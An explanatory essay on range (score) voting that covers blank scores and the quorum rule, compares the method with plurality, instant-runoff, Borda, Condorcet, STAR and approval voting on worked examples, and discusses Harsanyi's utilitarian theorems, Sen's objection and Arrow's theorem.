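# Range voting and the utilitarian case for it

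## How range voting works and the argument for it

Range voting is a method of electing one winner from several candidates. Each voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. It is also called score voting, evaluative voting or utilitarian voting. Product reviews and gymnastics competitions use much the same procedure, but public elections rarely do.

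Most electoral systems collect only ordinal information from voters, meaning a single name or an order of preference. A score ballot collects cardinal information, which also shows how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Advocates of range voting hold that the best candidate is the one whose election would benefit the voters most in total, and that, because of this extra information, adding up the scores identifies that candidate more often than any rival method.

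### The ballot and the count

In *Range voting* (2000), the mathematician Warren Smith let voters score each candidate with any real number between −1 and +1, so a ballot in a five-candidate race might read (+1, −1, +0.3, −0.9, +1). Practical proposals use whole numbers. PlanetMath's *range voting* (2013) defines a single-digit form, with scores from 0 to 9, and a two-digit form, with scores up to 99. In *Range Voting versus other voting systems* (2007), Smith presented the Colorado legislature with a sample ballot that describes 9 as great, 5 as middling and 0 as terrible.

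Moving or stretching the whole scale makes no difference to the result as long as every voter scores every candidate. If 0 to 10 becomes −1 to +1, all the totals change by the same formula and stay in the same order. Advocates disagree about how many scores voters should choose from. The Munich economist Claude Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, preferred three scores, +1, 0 and −1, because voters know too little about politicians to make finer distinctions and many want to vote against somebody. In a later note, *Utilitarian voting*, he also worried that on a 100-point scale some voters would withhold the full 100 from a favourite who "is not perfect", while others would award it to get the most power out of their ballot. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, chose 0 to 5 for a related method because early simulations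 had shown diminishing returns from longer scales, and research on questionnaires suggests that mental effort becomes a limit after six or seven options.

Range votes are counted by adding up each candidate's scores. With twelve candidates, a polling station needs to report twelve totals, plus the number of voters who scored each candidate if the rule uses averages and allows blanks. Smith contrasts this with methods based on rankings. Comparing twelve candidates two at a time takes 66 counts, and instant-runoff voting may require sending the central office either every ballot or a tally for each of the about 480 million possible rankings.

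### Blank scores and the quorum rule

Totals and averages pick the same winner when every voter scores every candidate, but they can pick different winners when voters may decline to score a candidate they know nothing about. The Center for Range Voting, the American advocacy group that Smith helped to found, recommends averages and an explicit "no opinion" mark, X. Its page *Blanks (Xs)* gives the example of five voters who score a candidate 9, 15, X, 72 and X. The average is 96 divided by 3, or 32, the same as if the two abstainers had not voted. Counting the blanks as zeros would lower it to 19.2.

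The argument for leaving blanks out of a candidate's average is statistical. If 5,000 dice are rolled and 4,000 end up under the couch, the sensible estimate of their sum extrapolates from the 1,000 in view rather than counting the hidden ones as zeros. This works because the visible dice are a fair sample. The people who have heard of an obscure candidate may well be the candidate's friends, in which case the extrapolation goes badly wrong. *Why the "quorum rule"* describes an extreme case in which a secret cabal of 0.1% of the voters gives its candidate 99 out of 99, everyone else writes X (a blank), and the candidate wins with a perfect average.

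The Center's remedy is a quorum rule: a winner must have at least half the score total of the candidate with the greatest score total. In an electorate of 100,000 the cabal's man collects 9,900 points. A rival whom everyone scores at 50 collects five million, so the bar stands at two and a half million. (The rule presupposes a scale that starts at zero, since with negative scores "half the greatest total" could mean almost anything.)

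*Why the 'half' cutoff in rule d?* describes several earlier attempts at this wording. The first version required numerical scores from half the voters. But two factions with 26% of the voters each could then disqualify the likely winner, whom the other 48% supported, by leaving that candidate blank. The Center lowered the bar to 33% and then to 25% to make such pacts harder. Abd ul-Rahman Lomax pointed out the opposite danger, that 26% of the voters could elect an unlisted candidate by writing in that person at the maximum score if nobody else thought to score them. Under the present rule this plan fails against any well-liked opponent, because a candidate who averages 90% of the maximum sets the bar at 45%, and the conspirators can supply only 26%.

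By contrast, STAR Voting, the method that Wolk and colleagues defend, counts a blank as zero and uses total scores. According to its website, this keeps little-known candidates from gaining an unintended advantage. The Center replies that this rule punishes candidates for being unknown, whatever their quality. It also expects few obscure candidates to benefit from blanks, because many voters give candidates they don't know a zero anyway. In its exit poll on the 2004 presidential election, zeros outnumbered blanks by more than 70%.

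### Who made the case

Smith wrote the founding paper in December 2000 at the NEC research laboratory in Princeton. It combined theorems about rational voting with a computer comparison of 31 voting systems, in which range voting performed best. In August 2005, according to *About CRV's co-founders*, Smith and the engineer Jan Kok set up the Center for Range Voting, which has since published many hundreds of web pages on the subject.

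Hillinger reached the same rule from economics, and used the name "utilitarian voting" for all methods in which voters may give any candidate any score on a given scale. Hillinger treats an election as a problem of measurement. Someone sorting sticks by whether they are longer than a metre would never decide in advance that only one may count as long, yet an ordinary ballot imposes that restriction by letting the voter mark only one name. Schools, firms and pollsters combine judgments by letting people rate freely and then averaging the ratings, and Hillinger asks why political elections should be the exception. One answer is that voters have a stake in the result, and so a reason to distort their scores, whereas an examiner marking thirty scripts usually has no stake in which student comes first.

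Scoring predates both writers. Albert Heckscher proposed in an 1892 dissertation that voters assign each alternative a number between −1 and +1. The Center's chronology, *Who invented score voting?*, traces scoring much further back, to the Republic of Venice, and reports that Venice elected its doges with a three-point scale from 1268 to 1797. Hillinger reads the same historical research more cautiously. Some Venetian elections used three kinds of ball, for favour, opposition and doubt, but two kinds were probably more usual, and two negative balls out of nine amounted to a veto. This system was related to range voting but strongly biased against disliked candidates.

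### The rival methods

Four of the main rivals use nothing beyond the order of preference, or even less than that.

In plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate named most often wins. In instant-runoff voting, also called the alternative vote or Hare's method, voters rank the candidates. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, until someone has a majority. The Borda count turns ranks into points. With *n* candidates, a first place earns *n* − 1 points, a second place *n* − 2, and so on down to 0 for last (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Voting Methods*).

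Condorcet methods also use rankings, but compare every pair of candidates head to head. A candidate who beats each of the others is the Condorcet winner, and these methods elect that candidate whenever there is one. Sometimes there is none, because a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Condorcet methods differ in how they resolve such a cycle.

The remaining three use ballots that look more like score ballots. In approval voting, voters mark as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most marks wins, so it is range voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, in which voters grade the candidates and the one with the highest median grade wins. STAR voting, short for "score then automatic runoff", dates from 2014. Voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals become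 finalists. As Wolk and colleagues describe it, each ballot then counts as one full vote for the finalist it scores higher.

### One election counted eight ways

Take 100 voters and three candidates, with honest scores from 0 to 10.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **550** | **845** | **450** |

In one example election, a small majority of voters likes candidate A best and finds B nearly as good. The minority likes C best, finds B nearly as good and cannot stand A. Range voting elects B by a wide margin, while nearly every other method elects A.

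| Method | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | A 550, B 845, C 450 | B |
| Plurality | A 55, B 0, C 45 | A |
| Instant-runoff | A has 55 first places, a majority in round one | A |
| Borda | A 110, B 100, C 90 | A |
| Condorcet methods | A beats B and C, each by 55 to 45 | A |
| Majority judgment | medians: A 10, B 8, C 0 | A |
| STAR (on the same 0–10 scores) | finalists B and A; A wins the runoff 55 to 45 | A |
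| Approval (voters approve above their own average) | A 55, B 100, C 45 | B |

If all 100 voters instead thought poorly of B and gave B a 1, every ranking would stay the same, with 55 ballots ranking the candidates A, B, C and 45 ranking them C, B, A. Plurality, instant-runoff, Borda and Condorcet methods must therefore each elect the same winner as before. Under range voting, B's total falls from 845 to 100, and A wins instead with 550. A method that uses only rankings cannot distinguish an election with a widely liked compromise candidate from one with a widely disliked compromise candidate.

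Majority judgment and STAR do use the scores, but they still elect A in the original election. Under majority judgment, A's median grade is 10 because more than half the voters gave A a 10, and it would be 10 whether the other 45 gave A a 0 or a 9. Under STAR, B enters the runoff with the highest total score. But the runoff counts each A supporter's 2-point preference for A over B the same as each C supporter's 9-point preference for B over A, so A wins 55 to 45.

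The result under approval voting is harder to predict because it depends on how much voters must like a candidate to approve of them. The 55 have an average score of 6 across the three candidates and the 45 an average of about 6.3, so if all voters approve every candidate above their own average, they all approve B, and B wins. Smith proves that voting this way gives the best expected result for a voter who thinks every tie between two candidates is equally likely. But if the 55 approve only A, the count is A 55, B 45, C 45, and A wins. The result under Hillinger's three-point scale also depends on how voters mark B. A wins if both groups mark B as neutral, with totals of A 10, B 0 and C −10, but B wins with 100 if both mark B as favourable.

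Smith gives another example, from the mathematician Donald Saari, to explain why a finer scale is useful. Of 1,000 voters, 999 slightly prefer A to B and put C far behind, while one slightly prefers C to B and puts A far behind. If everyone approves two candidates, B wins with 1,000 approvals to A's 999, although all but one of the voters prefer A. Suppose instead that voters can give any score from 0 to 1. If just 12 of the 999 honestly score A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while everyone else gives 1 to their top two candidates and 0 to the third, B's total drops to 998.8 and A wins with 999.

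### The argument in five premises

Range voting elects B in the 55/45 election because B has the highest total score, but whether B *ought* to win needs an argument. Hillinger argues that if the scores on the ballots can stand as the voters' utilities, then the candidate with the highest total is the one a utilitarian would choose. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a voter, in which the size of differences has meaning. Hillinger's condition contains several claims that a person could accept or reject separately. With the ethical claim and the comparison with other methods added, the full case has five premises.

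1. **Voters have cardinal utilities.** There is a fact about how much better one outcome is for a voter than another. For each of the 55, the step from B up to A really is a quarter of the step from C up to B. If people have only an order of preference, the numbers 10, 8 and 0 say no more than "A, then B, then C".

2. **Utilities are comparable between people.** It makes sense to judge that a C supporter loses more when A replaces B than an A supporter gains. Many economists have denied this. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem of 1951 set the terms for modern social choice theory, wrote that such comparisons have "no meaning".

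3. **The best outcome has the largest sum of utilities.** Smith adopts this as the definition of "best for society". The candidate whose election gives the greatest sum is the utilitarian winner. In the example, choosing A over B gains 2 points for each of 55 people and costs 9 points for each of 45, a gain of 110 against a loss of 405. One can grant that these amounts are comparable and still object to adding them, for instance out of a belief that a majority has a right to its first choice. John Harsanyi's theorems, from the 1950s, are the best-known attempt to derive the sum from weaker assumptions.

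4. **Scores report utilities well enough.** A ballot has a top and a bottom, and utilities need not. Smith considers letting voters write down raw utilities and rejects the idea at once, because a single liar could claim an enormous number and decide the election. On a bounded scale the natural honest vote is a normalised one, in which the favourite gets the top score, the least liked candidate gets the bottom score, and the others fall in between in proportion:

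   score = 10 × (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

Dividing by each voter's own range removes any difference in how much the election matters to different people. Smith notes that honest normalised scores are certain to elect the utilitarian winner if that range is the same for everyone. If the range varies, they may elect someone else. Suppose the election mattered *w* times as much to each of the 55 as to each of the 45. The ballots would be the same as in the table, but A would have the greater sum of utilities if 110*w* exceeded 405, or *w* was above about 3.7. The words "well enough" in the premise therefore require that such differences be modest or mostly cancel out across a large electorate.

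5. **Adding scores stays closer to the utilitarian winner than rival methods do, even when voters are strategic.** A strategic vote is a ballot chosen for its likely effect on the result, given what the voter expects others to do. The 55 have an obvious one available. If they all cut B from 8 to 0, the totals become A 550, B 405 and C 450, and their favourite wins after all. Smith's main evidence that range voting keeps its lead despite such exaggeration is a set of simulated elections scored by Bayesian regret, the average utility lost when a method misses the utilitarian winner.

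The premises build on one another. Utilities must be cardinal before they can be compared between people, and comparable before their sum can be maximised. Someone who accepts the first three premises has a standard for judging elections but no reason yet to prefer range voting, since a different method might meet that standard more often. The last two premises supply that reason, and they depend on how people actually fill in ballots. Range voting may miss the utilitarian winner in many elections and still satisfy the fifth premise, provided that plurality, instant-runoff, Condorcet and other methods lose more utility on average.

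## Why the sum of utilities should decide

Utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and for most of its history its defenders took the summing for granted. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person. But the philosopher Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never justified summing in particular. The economist John Harsanyi offered two justifications in the 1950s. Both rely on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 method of measuring utility by choices among gambles.

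### Measuring utility with gambles

In the 55/45 election, each of the 55 A supporters scored A at 10, B at 8 and C at 0. To check whether 8 is the right number for B, offer one of them a choice. She can have B for certain, or a lottery that elects A with some probability and C otherwise. If the chance of A is 99% she takes the lottery, and if it is 1% she takes B. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. If that point lies at 80%, the utility of B is

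0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

If she had thought B only slightly better than C, she might have accepted a 10% chance of A in place of B, and B would be worth 1.

The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists them. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If they find one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, they find the first at least as good as the third (transitivity). If they prefer one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both doesn't change that preference (independence). If they prefer one outcome to a second and the second to a third, some lottery between the best and the worst is better than the middle outcome, and another is worse (continuity). Anyone who satisfies all four axioms always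 prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

The endpoints 10 and 0 are only a convention. Multiplying all of a voter's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, gives new numbers that fit the same choices equally well. These changes preserve the ratios between gaps but can change their size. Choices between gambles alone therefore cannot show whether ten points mean as much to an A supporter as to a C supporter.

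### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, proposed that a moral judgment is the choice a person would make without knowing which member of society they would be. An observer choosing the winner of the 55/45 election this way would have an equal chance of becoming any of the 100 voters. She would take on that voter's tastes and circumstances, so her present opinion of the candidates doesn't matter. Electing A gives her a 55% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 0, an expected utility of 5.5. Electing B gives 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 9 = 8.45, and electing C gives 4.5.

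These are the candidates' average scores in the range-voting count. In general, the observer's expected utility is the mean of everyone's utility. When the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest mean also has the highest sum. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) thought this followed "without any additional ethical postulates", since the equal chances already give every person the same weight.

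The calculation assumes that being an A supporter under A is as good as being a C supporter under C, because it scores both at 10. It also treats a conflict between people as a risk to one person. A gambler who accepts a 45% chance of 0 risks her own prospects, but a society that elects A imposes the loss on 45 people who never agreed to the bet. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, replies that the objection, read narrowly, might defeat one argument for utilitarianism without defeating others. Harsanyi's second theorem is a good candidate for an argument that survives, because it doesn't require anyone to imagine living other people's lives.

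### The aggregation theorem

The theorem of 1955 has three premises, here in the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that person, satisfies the four axioms. Person *i* therefore has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function *Uᵢ*.
2. The moral ranking of lotteries, from better to worse overall, also satisfies the axioms, and so has a utility function *W*.
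3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

The conclusion is that, apart from an arbitrary constant,

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *aₙUₙ*, with every weight *aᵢ* positive.

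The premises lead to a sum even though addition doesn't appear in any of them. Suppose a society has two people, Ann and Bob, whose utilities run from 0 to 1. Let (*x*, *y*) be an outcome worth *x* to Ann and *y* to Bob, and set *W*(0, 0) = 0.

Compare two coin tosses. One gives (*x*, *y*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (*x*, 0) on heads and (0, *y*) on tails. In both, Ann has an even chance of *x* or 0, and Bob has an even chance of *y* or 0. Neither of them has any reason to care which toss takes place, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. Their expected values of *W* must therefore be equal:

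½*W*(*x*, *y*) + ½*W*(0, 0) = ½*W*(*x*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *y*), and so *W*(*x*, *y*) = *W*(*x*, 0) + *W*(0, *y*).

If Bob's utility is fixed at 0, then by the definition of her utility, Ann is indifferent between *x* for certain and a probability *x* of getting 1 (and otherwise 0). Bob is unaffected, so the moral ranking must also rank the two equally, which means *W*(*x*, 0) = *x* × *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob. Writing *a* for *W*(1, 0) and *b* for *W*(0, 1) gives *W*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by*.

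The sketch assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. This is false in an election, where everyone gets the same winner. Later mathematicians proved the theorem without the assumption, but the premises then may not fix each person's weight. In the 55/45 election, for example, all 55 A supporters have the same utilities, so the ranking of the candidates can determine only the group's total weight, not each member's share.

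Even where the weights are unique, the premises don't make them equal. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore calls the rules that Harsanyi derived "weighted utilitarian". Unequal weights matter for elections because a large enough weight on each A supporter puts A ahead of B without violating any premise of the theorem. To exclude this, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. For Ann and Bob, this makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, so *a* = *b*. But it does so only if Ann's 1 and Bob's 1 are the same level of well-being, which presupposes that such levels can be compared between people.

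Critics have also attacked the premises. Suppose a hospital has one bed and two equally ill patients, and giving the bed to either is equally good. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for the bed is no better than handing it to one of them, although many people think the toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi against other critics but call objections of this kind weighty.

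The Pareto principle has a weakness of its own that matters for voting. The theorem assumes that everybody has the same probabilities, but real voters disagree about what a candidate will do. Half the voters may favour a candidate because they expect her to raise tariffs, and the other half because they expect her to cut them. All of them prefer her to her rival, yet half of them must be wrong. One can defer to people's tastes without deferring to their forecasts, so unanimity of this kind is poor evidence that electing her would be better for everyone.

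### Whether the theorem is about welfare

Harsanyi believed that the theorem established utilitarianism. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in 1977 that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such", and John Weymark later developed the point. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility combines how much a person gains from an outcome with how willing they are to take risks. Every voter's utility could, for example, be the square root of their welfare.

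| | Utility: 55 voters | Utility: 45 voters | Total utility | Welfare: 55 voters | Welfare: 45 voters | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 550 | 100 | 0 | 5,500 |
| B | 6 | 6 | **600** | 36 | 36 | 3,600 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 450 | 0 | 100 | 4,500 |

Because these voters dislike risk, they would accept B in place of a 60% chance of their favourite, although B gives them only 36% of the welfare their favourite would. B therefore has the highest total utility but the lowest total welfare. If utilitarians care about welfare, they should want A, so using Harsanyi's theorem seems to have led them to the wrong candidate.

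Karni and Weymark put the objection in terms of representation. Preferences that satisfy the axioms determine only which lottery is better. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are one way to represent those preferences, and any increasing transformation of them, such as squaring the numbers in the table, works just as well. But after a nonlinear transformation, the moral ranking is no longer a weighted sum of the individual numbers. Harsanyi was unimpressed by this objection. He wrote that it would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation" to refuse to call these utilities welfare if society must weigh people's interests by them anyway.

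One answer to Sen is that utility and welfare rise in strict proportion. They do if a lottery is better for a person exactly when its expected well-being is higher, a claim known as Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that a moderately good life for certain is no better than an even chance of doubling its well-being or losing all of it, which few people believe at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest indirect support for the hypothesis. The theorem and impartiality together imply that everyone must have the same attitude to risk in well-being, and risk neutrality looks like the natural choice because it is symmetrical. But they call this required agreement incredible, and a reader might take it as a reason to doubt the premises.

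Greaves questions whether there was ever an independent quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. Suppose that warehouse movers can tell which of two boxes is larger by seeing which fits through the door. If someone then calls one box "twice the size" of another, this might mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and the door test can't show which is right. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate when the classical utilitarians used it, and that Harsanyi was entitled to define it using gambles. Other methods would define it differently, such as asking how many years in a worse state are as good as one year in a better state, or counting the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure. On Greaves's account, then, Sen and Harsanyi disagree mainly about words. This defends Harsanyi against the charge of error, but other people are still free to choose and add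 up a different measure, which might elect a different candidate.

Fleurbaey and Mongin grant Sen that welfare can be measured independently, and try to show that this measure must agree with Harsanyi's. They start with an observer who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and suppose that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and respects everyone's indifference between lotteries. By Harsanyi's theorem, the same ranking must also come from a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Given enough variety in people's possible levels of welfare, the two sums can rank all outcomes alike only if each person's welfare is a straight-line function of his or her utility, and so cannot be, for example, its square root.

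Suppose the voters in the table face a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Each voter has an expected utility of 6 from B and 5 from the toss, so all 100 prefer B. But the expected total of welfare is only 3,600 from B and 5,000 from the toss, so anyone who maximises that total must choose the toss against every voter's preference.

This is a strong reply to Sen, but it leaves the weights unequal and convinces only those who accept the Pareto principle for risky choices. It has not ended the debate. *Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich, 2022) derives a measure of welfare from working hypotheses it presents as natural, finds that this measure differs from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and argues that the difference changes analyses of social welfare.

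### From welfare to ballots

Harsanyi's theorems concern the value of outcomes, but an election provides only ballots. *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting* (Hillinger, 2004) connects the two by using ballot scores to represent the voters' utilities.

Hillinger also wanted to persuade people who reject utilitarianism as an ethical principle. He imagines a constitutional convention whose delegates must choose a voting rule for future elections. They are perfectly selfish but do not know what the elections will be about. Each assumes that any of the *N* ballots in a future election is equally likely to express her own preferences. If *sᵢⱼ* is the score that voter *i* gives candidate *j*, her expected utility from *j*'s victory is

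(1/*N*) × (*s*₁ⱼ + *s*₂ⱼ + … + *s*ₙⱼ), where *n* = *N*,

which is simply *j*'s average score. She does best under a rule that always elects the candidate with the highest average, and since the same is true of every delegate, they choose range voting unanimously.

The argument resembles Harsanyi's, except that Hillinger's delegates are supposed to believe that the chances are equal. Harsanyi's observer only assumes equal chances in order to be impartial, so it does not matter that they are fictional. The delegates are supposed to believe in them because members of one society have similar tastes. If candidate *a* gets twice as many votes as *b*, a delegate is supposed to be twice as likely to vote for *a*. A delegate from a lasting minority or majority knows that this is not true of her. Someone who expects to be among the 55 in every election gets 10 each time from plurality voting and 8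 from range voting. If she is as selfish as Hillinger stipulates, she will vote for plurality, so the convention will not be unanimous.

Normalised scores also hide differences in stakes. If the election matters four times as much to each of the 55 as to each of the 45, a delegate who is equally likely to be any of the 100 expects a utility of 0.55 × 40 = 22 from A and 0.55 × 32 + 0.45 × 9 = 21.65 from B. She would want A to win, but B still wins the vote.

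Sen's problem also arises in practice. In the electorate with square-root utilities, a voter thinking of gambles will give B a 6, while one thinking of how much good B would do relative to the favourite's 100 units of welfare will give B 3.6. Both voters are honest. If everyone writes 6, B wins with 600 points to A's 550, but if everyone writes 3.6, B gets 360 and A wins. No ballot in use mentions lotteries, so it is hard to know which kind of number voters have in mind.

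Finally, delegates who are selfish at the convention will presumably also be selfish when they vote. Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's theory of moral rules as a two-stage game in which people first cooperate to choose the best rules and then compete for their own advantage within them. Hillinger's convention has the same two stages, and in the second, a voter has no selfish reason to report her utilities if other scores would serve her better. The derivation therefore supports range voting among honest voters whose stakes are roughly equal. Any broader case for it needs evidence about how people vote.

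### The worst-off voter

Even if every ballot reported utilities perfectly, one could still object to adding them up. A sum ignores how the utility is distributed. In this election, assume that the numbers are comparable between voters:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 voters | 10 | 6 |
| Each of 40 voters | 1 | 6 |
| **Sum** | **640** | 600 |
| **Worst-off voter** | 1 | **6** |

The sum favours A, because a gain of 4 for 60 people outweighs a loss of 5 for 40 people. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose principles by the maximin rule, which ranks options only by the worst position anyone might occupy. That rule favours B. Prioritarianism, a milder view on which everyone counts but gains for people who are worse off count more, also favours B. One version adds the square roots of the utilities, which gives B about 245 and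 A about 230. Designers of voting rules can pursue egalitarian goals like these instead of maximising the sum.

Utilitarians find maximin easy to attack. Suppose 99 voters would get 10 from A and one would get 1, while everybody would get 2 from B. Maximin elects B, taking 8 points from each of 99 people to give one point to the hundredth. Harsanyi (1975) argued that Rawls's principle leads to absurd decisions and would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate in any way, including people in reasonably good health.

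Prioritarianism avoids that result, so the utilitarian needs a different argument against it, based on the aggregation theorem. Suppose lots will decide which of the 100 people become the group of 60 and which the group of 40. Before the draw, every person expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 from A and 6 from B, so everyone prefers A. After the draw, the prioritarian chooses B, whoever is in each group. If choosing B is also right before the draw, prioritarianism overrides a unanimous preference. Giving extra weight to the badly off thus conflicts with the Pareto principle for risky choices.

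A prioritarian can answer that voters in real elections already know which group they are in. The 40 get little comfort from knowing they might have been among the 60. Some philosophers therefore keep the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain and give it up when they are risky. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must accept that a policy can be worse overall even though everyone has good reason to want it in advance.

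Choosing by the sum is also less harsh to minorities in practice than the example may suggest. A euro usually brings more utility to a poor person than to a rich one, so utilitarians often favour redistribution without any special concern for equality. In the original 55/45 election, the candidate with the highest sum is also best for the worst-off voter, while a majority vote elects A and leaves 45 people with a utility of 0.

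### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the sum should include personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, but not external preferences, about what other people do or get. In an example from the entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, one person's wish to be rich should count, and so should a neighbour's, but not the first person's wish that the neighbour be poor. Dworkin held that counting such wishes is double counting and denies people the equal respect that utilitarianism promises them.

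Suppose 40 voters belong to a minority. Candidate P would protect them from discrimination and is worth 10 to each of them, while candidate Q is worth 4. The other 60 have nothing personal at stake and would score both candidates at 5. P then wins by 700 to 460. But if the 60 give P a 0 solely because they dislike the minority, P's total falls to 400 and Q wins.

Utilitarians disagree about how to respond. As Riley reports, Harsanyi held that a rational utilitarianism could exclude some preferences because of their content, including those that show undue bias for or against other people's interests. The philosopher Richard Hare was reluctant to exclude any. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses the first approach under the heading "laundering preferences". Laundering is difficult even in theory, since prejudice can also shape what people want for themselves. A wish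 to live among people of one's own kind, for example, concerns both one's own life and who else may live there.

An election cannot filter out malicious preferences because ballots show scores without the reasons for them. The returning officer cannot tell a 0 given out of malice from a 0 given out of fear for one's job. Hillinger accepts this and places the evaluation of individual preferences outside voting theory. A utilitarian who agrees with Harsanyi must filter preferences before the election, for instance through constitutional rights that put some policies out of reach of any majority. Dworkin likewise thought of rights as a protection against external preferences.

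Other voting methods do not filter out malice either, and in one respect they handle it worse. If the 60 voters are only mildly prejudiced and lower P's score from 5 to 2, range voting still elects P, by 520 to 460. A majority vote elects Q by 60 to 40, however slight the prejudice.

### Satisfaction, welfare and moral judgment

Voters can also depart from their own interests without any ill will. Some are mistaken about what a candidate will do for them, and others understand their interests well enough but vote for other reasons.

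Because people can be mistaken, a utilitarian has to decide which of their preferences to count. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones and treats satisfaction separately. Satisfaction does not always match getting what one wants, because people do not always learn whether they got it. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, argues that frustrating a desire harms a person even if he never finds out, and gives the example of breaking promises made to someone on his deathbed. On this view, a voter who wants a distant forest to survive loses something if the new government secretly fells it. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasant experience would see no loss. A range voting score can express either kind of concern, so a candidate's total mixes them.

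Voting by conscience is harder to reconcile with this argument. Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences from the impartial preferences they have when they take a moral point of view, and he constructed the impartial ones from the personal ones. A ballot may express either kind. If all voters score the candidates by what would be best for the country, the total pools 100 opinions about which candidate has the highest sum of utilities, instead of adding up the utilities themselves. That may work quite well, as averaging several examiners' marks does, provided the voters do not all err in the same direction.

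An electorate that mixes the two kinds of voter can make a worse choice than one made up entirely of either kind. Suppose A is better than B by 2 points for each of 60 voters and worse by 4 points for each of the other 40. B has the greater sum of utilities, since the 40 would lose 160 points under A and the 60 would gain only 120. If 20 of the 40 defer to the larger group out of consideration and score the candidates as its members do, the ballots show a gain of 160 points from A and a loss of only 80. A then wins, because the considerate voters' ballots count the larger group's interests a second time and leave out their own.

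The utilitarian's best answer is to ask voters to score candidates by their own interests and leave the balancing of those interests to the count. Nobody can enforce this request in a secret ballot, and many citizens would think it wrong to comply because they have learned that a good voter puts the public interest first.

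## Arrow's theorem and the axioms that single out range voting

Harsanyi derived the sum of utilities from choices among gambles. Social choice theorists usually start instead with conditions that any acceptable method of collective choice should satisfy, and ask which methods satisfy all of them. Kenneth Arrow began this approach as a graduate student, and in 1951 he concluded that no method does. Advocates of range voting reply that Arrow considered only methods based on rankings, and that other theorems of the same kind single out range voting. They are right on both points, but avoiding Arrow's result and proving the later theorems each require assumptions that a critic can reject.

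### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow looked for a procedure that turns the rankings of a fixed group of people into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists his conditions in their modern form:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
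3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one candidate to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of two candidates depends only on how each person orders those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no procedure satisfies all five.

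Majority votes between pairs of candidates satisfy independence but can produce a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. In the 55/45 election, it puts A first, with 110 points to B's 100. If 11 of the 45 C supporters moved B above C, B would have 111 points and win, even though no voter had changed their ranking of A and B.

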